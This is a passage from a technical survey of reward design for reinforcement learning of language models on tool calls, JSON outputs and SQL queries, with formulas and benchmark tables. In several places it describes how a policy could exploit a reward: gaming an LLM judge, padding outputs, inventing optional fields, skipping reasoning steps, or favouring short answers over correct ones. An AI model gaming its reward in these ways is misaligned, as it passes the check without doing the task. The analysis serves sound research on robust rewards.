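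The step that pairs predicted calls with reference calls can also act as a gate. Laskar and colleagues use a weighted sum, but they pair calls by function name and compare arguments only within a pair, so Output A gets 0.2 for its format and nothing for its arguments.

Their formula has a different weakness, which is that it averages the argument score over only the pairs it matches, so omitting a call doesn't lower that average. If a user asks for a flight and a hotel, a policy that correctly books only the flight scores 0.85. If it also calls the hotel tool but gets every value wrong, it scores 0.75. Attempting the hotel call raises the score only if the policy gets more than 40 percent of that call's arguments right.

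MATCH has the opposite gap, since it doesn't penalize extra calls. A policy that books both the train and the flight earns the full tool-call reward. ToolRL's formula would lower the score from 3 to 2.4 because the sets of tool names differ, and Laskar and colleagues deduct 0.1 for the extra call.

### What the gate adds

*MATCH* compares the gate with an all-or-nothing reward and with ToolRL's sum, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and ToolRL's 4,000 training examples. It also tests each reward with a *curriculum*, a rule for choosing which examples to train on. The curriculum estimates each prompt's difficulty from the rewards its rollouts earn, and in each pass through the data it selects the prompts of roughly average difficulty plus the hardest 30 percent of the harder prompts.

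| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL V3, all data | BFCL V3, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL's sum | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| MATCH's gate | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

Without the curriculum, the gate beat the sum by 2.35 points on API-Bank, which is 14 of its 597 test cases, and by 1.89 points on BFCL. Most BFCL categories improved a little. The largest clear gain was in longer conversations, where the score rose from 11.25 to 15.38 percent. These are single scores, and sampling could produce a difference of 14 cases on API-Bank.

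The all-or-nothing row without the curriculum is weaker evidence. Its API-Bank score, its BFCL total and four of its BFCL category scores are identical to those that Feng and colleagues published for Tool-N1 a year earlier. The figures probably come from that study, whose runs may have used different training settings. The comparison between the sum and the gate doesn't have this problem.

MATCH's headline scores of 72.19 and 62.87 depend heavily on the curriculum. On API-Bank, the full system beat ToolRL's sum by 7.87 points, but the gate alone accounts for less than a third of that gain. The curriculum added 5.52 points to the gate and only 1.01 to the sum, possibly because it uses the reward to estimate difficulty. If a wrong tool with correct arguments scores well, a prompt on which the policy always picks the wrong tool will look easy, and the curriculum may skip it. The all-or-nothing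 reward can't cause that error, and it also gained 4.35 points more from the curriculum than the sum did.

The size of this interaction is uncertain. Of the 33 extra cases the curriculum gained with the gate, 27 came from the hardest of API-Bank's three levels, which has only 131 cases. When the curriculum started from random difficulty estimates, the overall score was 65.83, slightly below the gate's score with no curriculum. Under the full curriculum, rewarding only the tool name scored 64.15, close to the 65.33 for ToolRL's much more detailed sum.

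The benefit varied widely among other models. The table compares API-Bank scores after full MATCH training, including the curriculum, with the scores Qian and colleagues published for ToolRL.

| Model | ToolRL | MATCH | Extra cases right, of 597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.15 | 63.82 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.00 | 68.17 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.13 | 65.66 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.66 | 72.19 | 45 |

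For the smallest model, the gate and the curriculum together made almost no difference. MATCH gives no credit for a single correct value, which may hold back a model that rarely gets all the values right.

### Multiplying the parts

Liu developed ToolRLA for an assistant that helps financial advisers look up portfolios, funds and compliance records. Its correctness score is a product:

$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

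S_name is 0 if the policy calls a tool that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. S_comp is the share of the required tools that the policy called. S_acc is the accuracy of the arguments, which Liu measures by running the calls in a test environment.

If the train-booking tool exists, output A passes the name check, but it calls none of the required tools, so the product is zero. Output B earns 0.67 if accuracy is the share of correct values. Multiplying also means that improving one part raises the score less when the other parts are low. A policy that calls one of two required tools with half its arguments right earns 0.25, and perfect arguments would raise this only to 0.5.

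Output C calls the right tool but earns nothing under the product, because its argument accuracy is zero. A gate would give it credit. If no rollout in a group gets any value right, they all score zero under the product, so calling the flight tool earns no more than calling the train tool. The product therefore suits a policy that already makes mostly reasonable calls, and Liu first trains the model to imitate 4,200 examples.

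ToolRLA then adds the product to rewards for format and efficiency, each worth up to 1, and deducts 10 for breaking a compliance rule. Output A therefore still earns 2 in total, compared with 3 for the right call. Booking both the train and the flight leaves the product at 1, but the unnecessary step reduces the efficiency reward from 1 to 0.

Liu tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 queries from the advisers. When the reward multiplied the three factors, 15 percent of tool calls had errors. Adding them instead raised this to 22 percent and lowered the share of completed tasks by 8 percentage points. A success-or-failure reward produced errors in 21 percent of calls, so partial credit reduced errors only when Liu multiplied the factors.

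That is a larger effect than MATCH found for its gate, but the queries are internal and the paper describes one system in one business. ToolRLA also uses a trained classifier to check for the subtler compliance violations, so it is not entirely rule-based.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

The rules so far change the reward, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes how GRPO turns several rewards into an advantage. Suppose a group has two rollouts, each of which can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If the first earns neither and the second earns one, GRPO adds up each rollout's rewards and assigns advantages of −1 and +1. If the second earns both, the advantages are still −1 and +1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between earning one reward and earning both.

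GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

The advantages are now −1 and +1 when the better rollout earns one reward, and −2 and +2 when it earns both. A final normalization across the whole batch keeps the size of the updates steady regardless of the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed.

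The next table treats outputs A to D as a group of rollouts and gives their advantages. In the last column, the tool name and the number of correct values count as separate rewards. The argument names match in all four outputs, so they contribute nothing to the advantages.

| Output | Sum | Gate | Product | Name and values normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong tool, values right | +0.23 | −1.63 | −0.96 | −0.92 |
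| B: one value wrong | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| C: all values wrong | −1.61 | +0.27 | −0.96 | −1.06 |
| D: right call | +1.15 | +1.09 | +1.35 | +1.39 |

The sum makes the wrong tool more likely, and MATCH's gate makes C's three wrong values more likely. The product and separate normalization avoid both errors in this group.

Separate normalization doesn't always distinguish A from B, though. If the group contains only these two outputs, A's disadvantage on the tool name cancels its advantage on the values, so both get zero. The same happens in an example Liu and colleagues use to show the benefit of their method. Three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward, and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. Liu and colleagues expect nonzero advantages from GDPO, but each rollout's two normalized scores add up to zero.

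SAPO avoids this cancellation by applying each level's advantage only to that level's tokens. None of the methods compared here does the same for the parts of a tool call.

GDPO's tool-calling experiment uses ToolRL's training data and normalizes two rewards, one for format and one for ToolRL's entire correctness score, so it also doesn't separate names from values. The results are averages over five runs. "Average accuracy" is the mean of BFCL's scores for curated requests, Live requests and longer conversations, so it isn't comparable with BFCL's overall score.

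| Model | Method | Live requests | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 50.63 | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| | GDPO | 55.36 | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 69.23 | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| | GDPO | 71.22 | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO improved every category for both models, but the gain may come from giving format more weight rather than from preserving information lost in the sum. ToolRL's correctness score has a range of six points and its format score a range of one. Normalizing them separately gives format a much larger influence whenever the rollouts differ on both. The tool-calling tests don't include GRPO with a higher weight on format, which would show how much of the gain comes from this reweighting.

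Liu and colleagues tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, since that also preserves differences in the size of the rewards. On the 1.5B model, correctness during training rose about as high as with GDPO, but none of the final model's responses had the correct format.

They also found that separate normalization doesn't stop a policy from favoring an easy reward. In mathematics training, their policies quickly learned to keep answers short, sacrificing correctness. Reducing the weight on length had little effect until it was a quarter of the weight on correctness.

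A gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems under GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Liu and colleagues make the easier reward depend on the harder one so that the policy can't collect it while neglecting the main task. MATCH does the reverse, making the harder parts of a call depend on an easier one, because the arguments matter only if the call uses the right tool.

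GDPO requires keeping the scores separate until training computes the advantages. NVIDIA's guide *multi reward verification* shows how to do this for tool calls in NeMo Gym, a toolkit for building reinforcement learning tasks. The checker returns three scores of 0 or 1 instead of a total. One score covers the tool name and all the arguments together, so this example also treats the call itself as a single part.

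### Training a separate policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that normalization still makes the rewards compete, because they end up in the same update. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy to do well on each reward and another to imitate responses that fail on any of them. To choose the next token, PRISM adds up the scores that the positive policies give it and subtracts the score from the negative one:

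$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}$$

Here z_k⁺ is a token's score from the policy for reward *k*, z⁻ is its score from the negative policy, and α_k and γ are weights. All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so learning to imitate failures doesn't affect the shared model.

Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ToolRL's data and tested it on BFCL V3. They scored accuracy in two ways, which they call RLLA-style and BFCL-style.

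| Method | Correct format | Accuracy, RLLA-style | Accuracy, BFCL-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.98 | 7.20 | 49.27 |
| GRPO, rewards added | 64.43 | 27.82 | 51.27 |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied | 88.22 | 33.71 | 51.01 |
| GDPO | 93.81 | 36.38 | 52.13 |
| PRISM | 95.23 | 36.20 | 53.46 |

PRISM and GDPO are close, and each leads on one measure of accuracy. On format and RLLA-style accuracy, multiplying the rewards did much better than adding them, but on BFCL-style accuracy it did slightly worse. The figures for added rewards are the least certain, because the paper's scores for the three test categories in that row don't average to its overall scores.

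PRISM's main advantage is that developers can change the weights after training. Increasing the weight of the correctness, format or length policy improved the corresponding measure on Live requests. However, generating each token requires a pass through every policy, so three rewards take about four times the computation and memory of ordinary generation, although the passes can run in parallel. Like GDPO, PRISM treats correctness as one reward. Separate policies for tool names and values remain untested.

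### Penalties for side effects in longer tasks

An office task may require a dozen calls to several services, in many acceptable orders, so there is no single reference call to compare with. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, therefore reward the final result. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, in simulated companies with mail, chat, calendars, tickets and files. For each task, experts listed the requirements and the things that must not change.

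The reward is the share of requirements met, so a policy gets partial credit for an incomplete task. But a forbidden change or an unrequested side effect drops the reward to zero or below. For example, a policy that meets nine of ten requirements but sends one email it shouldn't have earns no positive reward.

The lists have a clear structure, but another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, does the scoring instead of fixed rules. It reads the agent's reply and the final state of the services, then decides which requirements the agent met. The policy could learn to exploit that judge's errors. The main test, AutomationBench, reduces this concern because it uses programmed checks on 600 tasks.

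| Measure on AutomationBench | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 14.8 | 27.5 |
| Tasks in which the model broke a rule | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Tasks in which it never opened the inbox or Slack | 74.3 | 41.2 |

In one task, a user asked the model to send statements to clients with unpaid balances, following the company's usual policy. The original model never opened the inbox, where a manager's message set a minimum balance, and it sent a statement to a client who owed less than that. The trained model read the message first and sent only the correct statement.

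A second training run suggests that the penalties mattered. Mehta and Chen trained another copy of the model on questions about PDF documents, with partial credit for meeting criteria but no penalty for side effects. Its pass rate on AutomationBench also rose, from 13.5 to 21.5 percent, but the share of tasks in which it broke a rule increased from 34.7 to 40.0 percent. The penalty may not be the only cause, because the two runs also used different tasks and tools, and Mehta and Chen didn't train on the office tasks without the penalty.

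## JSON and other fixed answer formats

Language models write JSON when they make tool calls. Companies also have them write JSON when extracting data from invoices, forms or screenshots, because other programs can read it. A JSON schema declares the fields and their types. It can also set limits, such as a minimum value, a list of allowed options or a pattern for phone numbers, and fields can be nested.

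Suppose a customer writes, "This is Ms Berg. I'd like two lamps, please." The schema asks for a customer and an item. The item needs a name and a quantity, which must be a whole number of at least 1. The right output is

```
{"customer": "Berg", "item": {"name": "lamp", "quantity": 2}}
```

A checker can test whether the text parses as JSON, whether it obeys the schema and whether its values match a reference answer. If a JSON order is missing its last brace, it doesn't parse. A quantity of 0 parses but breaks a schema that requires at least 1. An incorrect quantity of 5 passes both tests, and the checker can catch it only by comparing it with the reference answer. Parsing and schema checks need no reference answer, so developers can apply them to any prompt, but they don't show that the content is true.

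### Rewarding validity without a reference

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on about 37,000 JSON schemas from the web. For the complex schemas, neither automatic generators nor prompted models produced enough valid JSON for the policy to imitate, so the researchers had the policy write its own attempts and scored them with a validator.

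An all-or-nothing validity reward is sparse because one missing comma makes the whole output invalid. Their fine-grained validator returns the share of tokens that are correct. If every bracket, punctuation mark, field name and value counts as one token, Ms Berg's order has 17 tokens, and an order with a quantity of 0 scores 16/17, or 0.94. If the comma after "Berg" is missing, the parser stops there, so the validator splits the text at the error and pads it to check the rest. The output still earns credit for its valid parts. The order of seven sofas for Ms Dahl earns the full reward.

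This method relies partly on a learned reward model, which Lu and colleagues train alongside the policy. They add the advantages computed from its rewards to those computed from the validator's.

The share of valid outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 36.5 to 79.7 percent, compared with 60.6 percent after imitation training. In a shorter test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the share was 31.2 percent with an all-or-nothing check and 35.6 percent with the fine-grained validator. Letting the policy write comments about the structure as it went, with the validator ignoring them, had a larger effect and brought the share to 44.9 percent.

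### Three ways to score the values

With a reference answer, the reward can cover the content too. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, average the share of matching fields and the similarity in length:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching fields}}{\text{fields in either object}} + \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)$$

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, extract data from images. If *a* is the share of reference fields that the output gets right, their reward is

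$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the text doesn't parse} \\ a^2 & \text{if it obeys the schema} \\ 0.8\,a^2 & \text{if it parses but breaks the schema} \end{cases}$$

Squaring the fraction of fields makes the same improvement add more reward when the fraction is already high. Going from 50 to 60 percent of fields adds 0.11, while going from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.19.

*RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) sums separate terms to get the reward. An output earns 1 point if it parses, 1 if all the required field names appear, up to 0.4 for being in a labelled code block, and up to 0.5 for word overlap with the reference. It loses 0.01 points if its length is outside set limits.

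The table shows the results of applying the three formulas to Ms Berg's order, assuming that every output has the expected code block. The RL-Struct rewards are shown as a share of their maximum of 2.9.

| Output | Parses | Obeys schema | *Think Inside the JSON* | *SO-Bench* | *RL-Struct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantity 5 | yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
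| Quantity 0 | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Seven sofas for Ms Dahl | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Right values, last brace missing | no | no | 0 | −0.1 | 0.48 to 0.66 |

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm compares only the outermost fields, so an answer with the wrong quantity gets no credit for the correct name "lamp". Feng, Ma and colleagues count the item, its name and its quantity separately, and count the item as correct only if everything in it is correct. A wrong quantity therefore leaves two of four fields correct. The last cell gives a range because the score depends on whether the checker can still read the values in broken JSON.

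RL-Struct gives an output with the right form 83 percent of the maximum reward even if none of its values are correct. This matters less once every rollout in a group has the right form, because the points for form then cancel and GRPO compares the rollouts on content. Hu and Wu's training curves fit this account, with validity rising during the first 100 of 250 steps and content improving mainly afterwards.

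Other recent rewards give partial credit only to valid outputs. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026), on the analysis of real estate companies, gives invalid outputs zero and valid ones a weighted sum of field scores, with a tolerance for numbers. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), on scanned documents, gives zero to outputs that don't parse or break off early, and gives the rest continuous credit for structure, content and where they locate each element on the page.

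### Validity improved more than content

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) trains models to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a JSON format. The reward is −1 for an invalid diagram. Otherwise, it is the average of the diagram's scores for following the notation's rules, readability and similarity to a reference diagram.

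The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning. The models from Hu and Wu and from Rombach and colleagues had already learned to imitate examples. The rows use different measures of content, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Valid outputs, percent | Content measure | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 → 79.7 | right answers, average of four question sets | 84.6 → 83.6 |
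| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5 → 72.5 | same | 64.5 → 65.9 |
| *SO-Bench* | Apple's internal 3B | 58.7 → 72.0 | matching fields | 45.6 → 47.1 |
| Hu and Wu | Qwen3 4B | 72.1 → 92.1 | word overlap and a language model's rating | 80.0 → 84.5 |
| Rombach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 → 97.1 | similarity to the reference | 56.1 → 59.4 |
| Rombach and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | 74.3 → 96.2 | same | 59.5 → 56.7 |

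Validity rose by 13 to 63 points, and content by at most 4.5. This gap is expected for Lu and colleagues, whose validator doesn't check whether answers are right. Validity also improved far more than content in *SO-Bench*, which is more informative because that reward depends mainly on the values. Imitating reference answers for the same 14,000 examples gave better results on both measures, with 81.3 percent valid outputs and 54.9 percent matching fields. Feng, Ma and colleagues suspect that a model this small learns less from its own attempts than from the answers of stronger models.

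The source of the content gain in RL-Struct is unclear. Without the reward for parsing, validity fell to 68.3 percent, but the content score fell only to 83.0. Without the reward for required fields, the content score was 85.0. Hu and Wu didn't test the reward without its content term.

*Think Inside the JSON* doesn't isolate the effect of its reward either. After reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate 10,000 more examples, and they report benchmark scores only for the final model. It got 62.4 percent of fields right on average, compared with 41.4 percent for the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

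Better validity can still help users a lot. Rombach and colleagues score content only for valid diagrams. If they had counted invalid diagrams as zero, the Llama model's average similarity would have risen from 0.19 to 0.58, almost entirely because more of its diagrams were usable.

Giving content more weight didn't reliably help. When similarity to the reference counted three times as much as each of the other scores, the same Llama model produced 38 valid diagrams out of 105, compared with 102 under equal weights, and their similarity was lower too. Without prior imitation training, however, the heavier weight gave better results than equal weights. These runs are noisy. Without imitation training, Rombach and colleagues' two implementations of the same equal-weight formula produced 39 and 88 valid diagrams.

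### When the decoder guarantees the form

Developers can also enforce the form without training. *Constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema, so every completed output has the required form. If developers use it during training, every rollout gets the same reward for form, so that reward doesn't affect GRPO's advantages and the policy only has to learn the content.

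Hu and Wu tried constrained decoding on their 4-billion-parameter model, using a program called Outlines. All outputs were valid, but the content score was 79.5, compared with 84.5 after reinforcement learning. Generation was also about six times slower, though newer programs have reduced this slowdown.

Studies disagree about whether the constraint harms content. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) says ruling out invalid answers is a gain with almost no drawback, but its evidence comes mainly from simple word puzzles. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid schema leaves no space for intermediate calculations, which a small model may need, so the model may give a wrong answer in a valid form. In *SO-Bench*, two leading models of 2025 got fewer fields right with their providers' structured-output modes than with the schema in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 76.2 to 71.8 percent and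 GPT-5 from 64.5 to 62.7.

With complex schemas, even validity can drop. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on long documents, where valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 percent. None of the outputs for a schema with 369 fields were valid. The likely cause is that these modes don't support complex schemas well.

A grammar also can't express every rule. Rombach and colleagues' grammar guarantees well-formed JSON with the right top-level fields, but a diagram can still contain a forbidden arrow between two organizations' processes. So a reward for obeying such rules is still useful under constrained decoding.

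Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, apply reinforcement learning to the choices the grammar leaves open. In their example, the model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The model picks "real", the most likely permitted word, and ends up writing "real disaster" when the correct answer was "major success". The grammar allowed both words, but choosing "real" led to the wrong meaning.

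The method samples only outputs that the format's grammar allows and scores each with a frozen copy of the original model. One term of the score measures how likely the output is given the input, and the other measures how well the model could reconstruct the input from the output. The method calculates both terms without the grammar's restrictions. Otherwise, an unlikely word could look probable just because the grammar had ruled out the alternatives.

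Averaged over three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, this method improved constrained decoding by 9.8 points. Either term can fail when used alone. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to list names in news text, reconstruction alone lowered its score from 0.752 to 0.597, while both terms together raised it to 0.787. The method needs no reference answers, but it relies on a language model's judgment instead of checkable parts. If reference answers were available, developers could score the fields directly.

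### Rewards for length and number of fields

*Think Inside the JSON* includes length in its reward to encourage complete outputs, but an object of the right length with every value wrong earns 0.5. A policy could get this half of the reward by matching the typical length of an answer. We can't tell from the published scores whether that happened, because the model was then trained by imitation before it was scored.

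In *SO-Bench*, extra fields don't lower the score unless the schema forbids them. Feng, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their accuracy measure, which is also the basis of their reward. This encourages the policy to guess. If the schema has an optional field for a delivery date and the customer mentions none, an invented date doesn't lower the reward, and on other prompts a guess may match the reference. Wrong guesses do lower the reward if it is divided by the number of fields that appear in either the output or the reference, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

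Lu and colleagues' validator has a similar gap. Because it rewards the share of correct tokens, a policy can reduce the penalty for an error by adding more valid text. If Ms Berg's order contained a 100-token note that the schema allowed, a quantity of 0 would lower the reward by less than 1 percent instead of 6 percent.

*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), which converts documents and other media into JSON, penalizes both padding (more top-level units than the reference, or repeated long phrases) and omission (too few units, or missing content). These checks still need a reference. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) rewards valid JSON, the right field names and short outputs. Generic filler can meet all three criteria as well as an explanation based on the prompt can, so the framework also uses a language model as a judge.

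Training can also stop rewarding form once the reward no longer helps. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use a JSON schema check as one of six temporary rewards, with only one active at a time. When the score on separate development cases stops improving, they drop the active reward and return to the best earlier version of the model. The whole reinforcement learning stage raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on Chinese court cases only from 0.767 to 0.779, and this overall gain doesn't show how much the schema check contributed.

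### Reasoning steps in a fixed format

A fixed format can also make reasoning checkable. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images in numbered steps, each ending in a marked result. A program compares these results with those of a reference solution, keeping only the reference steps that an existing dataset labels as correct. It matches the results in order and uses each reference step at most once.

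If *m* of a response's *M* steps match, the reward is

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,\frac{m}{M}\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

F is 1 if the format is right, C is 1 if the final answer is right, and K is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. For example, the reference steps might give 6, 24 and 30, and the answer might be 30.

| Results of the steps | Final answer | Share of steps that match | Reward |
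|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 24, 30 | 30 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 5, 25, 30 | 30 | 1/3 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 6, 24, 31 | 31 | 2/3 | 0.10 |

The second response may be a valid solution by another route, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a solution would lose credit. The third skips all the intermediate work but earns the maximum, because the formula divides by the number of steps in the response. That division prevents padding but encourages leaving steps out. Dividing by the number of reference steps as well would remove that incentive.

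The fourth response gets no credit for its two correct steps, because the formula counts steps only when the final answer is right. If every rollout in a group is wrong but well-formed, all earn 0.10 and the group provides no training signal. StructReward therefore doesn't help with prompts the policy never solves. When every answer is right, it adds a signal by favoring the solutions closest to the reference.

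Three sizes of Qwen3-VL improved by 3.6 to 4.4 points on average over four benchmarks. The training also included imitation, exercises in judging the policy's own answers, and solutions with an error inserted by a stronger model. Removing the judging exercises lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 0.9 points, and removing the solutions with inserted errors lowered it by 1.4. Li and colleagues didn't compare their reward with one for the final answer alone, so the benefit of scoring the steps is unknown.

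## Database queries

Many organizations keep their records in relational databases, which store data in tables and answer queries written in SQL. A text-to-SQL model translates a plain-language question into an SQL query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives a simple example in which the question is how many orders customers placed in 2023, and the query counts the rows of an orders table whose year is 2023. Harder questions require combining several tables, and a company's database can have more than a thousand columns.

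The two usual benchmarks are Spider, with 200 databases, and BIRD, with 95 larger and messier ones. Both measure *execution accuracy*, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. Most of the scores below come from BIRD's 1,534 development questions, so one percentage point is about 15 questions.

### What a checker can compare

A checker can test whether a query runs and whether it uses the same tables and columns as the reference query. It can also compare the two queries clause by clause. SELECT lists what to return, FROM and JOIN specify the tables and how to combine them, and WHERE filters the rows. Longer queries may build named intermediate tables, which the checker can compare one at a time. It can also run the query and compare the result with the reference query's result.

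The comparison of results can contradict all the comparisons of form, because different queries can give the same answer. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, give an example from a BIRD database of molecules. The question asks which molecule contains the bond TR001_1_7. The reference query first finds the atoms that the bond connects, then looks up their molecule:

```
SELECT DISTINCT atom.molecule_id
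FROM atom JOIN connected ON atom.atom_id = connected.atom_id
WHERE connected.bond_id = 'TR001_1_7'
```

Their model noticed that the table of bonds already lists the molecule:

```
SELECT molecule_id FROM bond WHERE bond_id = 'TR001_1_7'
```

The table compares this direct query with a wrong one. The wrong query is the reference query with "=" changed to "<>" (not equal) in the last line, so it returns the molecules of all the other bonds.

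| Check against the reference | Direct query | Copy with <> |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without error | yes | yes |
| Tables in common | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Columns in common | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Matching clauses | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Result | right | wrong |

*ACE-SQL* found that, among correct queries from models that saw the whole database schema, 19.1 to 42.3 percent used a different set of columns from the reference query. The rate was higher on harder questions.

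Comparing results can let a wrong query pass if it returns the right result by luck. Spider therefore has a stricter test that runs each query on several versions of the database with different contents. In *ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.8 percent on the ordinary test and 83.7 percent on the stricter one, so about one in 17 of the queries that passed the ordinary test failed when the data changed.

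### Composite and execution-only rewards

Researchers disagree about whether to reward form as well as results. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. The composite reward in Reasoning-SQL (2025) adds up scores for the result, the choice of tables and columns, overlapping word sequences, valid syntax and a language model's judgment. Because of the last score, the reward isn't purely rule-based. Graph-Reward-SQL (2025) scores a query without running it, by comparing its syntax tree with the reference query's and giving stepwise credit for intermediate tables.

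Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues classify the rewards in Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 (2025) and SQL-R1 (2025) as execution-only. Arctic's developers left out other reward terms because they found that they made training unstable.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DualSQL*, list BIRD scores for three of these systems.

| System | Reward | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-SQL | composite | 64.0 | 65.3 | |
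| SQL-R1 | execution | 66.6 | 67.1 | |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | execution | 68.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 |

The execution-only systems are ahead, but this isn't a controlled comparison. SQL-R1, for instance, was first trained on 2.5 million synthetic examples, and its scores come from a majority vote over several queries. *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7B version scores 63.7 percent with a single query, about level with Reasoning-SQL's 64.0. Test conditions matter even more. In *CAPER*'s own tests (Ban, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the same SQL-R1 model scored 36.6 percent with a single query and 56.6 with a vote. The two single-query scores for this model differ by 27 points, far more than any difference in the table.

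*ReEx-SQL* offers a more controlled test. Its policy can run trial queries before giving a final one, and its reward adds five terms:

- The format term gives 1 for the required layout.
- The exact-match term gives 1 if the final query is identical to the reference.
- The execution term gives 1 if the query runs and another 1 if its result is right.
- The entity term is the share of the reference's tables and columns that the query uses.
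- The exploration term gives 1 for a right result. For a wrong one, it gives more the more trial queries the policy ran, and it drops to 0 if the policy repeats a trial query.

With the best weights that Dai and colleagues found, the maximum reward is 12. The direct query for the molecule gets 10 and the wrong copy gets between 7 and 8, so the right result still scores higher than the wrong one. But a copy of the reference gets the full 12. If a group of rollouts contains only right answers, training therefore makes the direct query less likely, although it is simpler and just as correct.

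Dai and colleagues removed one term at a time, starting from a different set of weights.

| Reward | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five terms | 60.9 |
| Without exploration | 59.2 |
| Without exact match | 58.0 |
| Without tables and columns | 57.8 |
| Without execution | 54.4 |

Removing either of the terms that compare a query's form with the reference lowered accuracy by about three points, or 45 questions. This suggests that rewarding form can help even though it penalizes valid alternatives. However, changing only the weights of the same five terms had nearly as large an effect, raising accuracy from 60.9 to as much as 63.4. Dai and colleagues also didn't train the policy on execution alone, so their results don't show how a well-tuned composite reward compares with Arctic's approach.

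### Credit for choosing tables and columns

Splitting the task is useful when the database is large. The policy first selects the relevant tables and columns, then writes a query using them. A checker can score the selection separately, because the reference query shows which columns are sufficient.

In TRUST-SQL, the policy doesn't see the schema at the start. It explores the database, proposes a set of tables and columns, writes and tests a query, and confirms its final answer. Jian and colleagues compute one advantage from the final result and format, which applies to every token, and another from the proposed selection, which applies only to tokens up to the proposal. Their standard selection reward is gated on the result:

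$$R_{\text{schema}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{right result}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{selection} = \text{reference's tables and columns}]$$

They compared this with two alternatives. The first gives credit for an exact selection even if the result is wrong. The second also requires a right result and a selection that includes everything in the reference, but if the selection has unnecessary columns, it reduces the reward instead of withholding it. A *turn* is one step of interaction with the database.

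| Selection credit | When the policy earns it | Weight | BIRD accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 60.9 | |
| Exact | always | 0.25 | 52.7 | 6.71 |
| Exact | only with a right result | 0.25 | 64.5 | 5.64 |
| Graded | only with a right result | 0.25 | 64.0 | 5.03 |
| Exact | only with a right result | 0.375 | 54.2 | |

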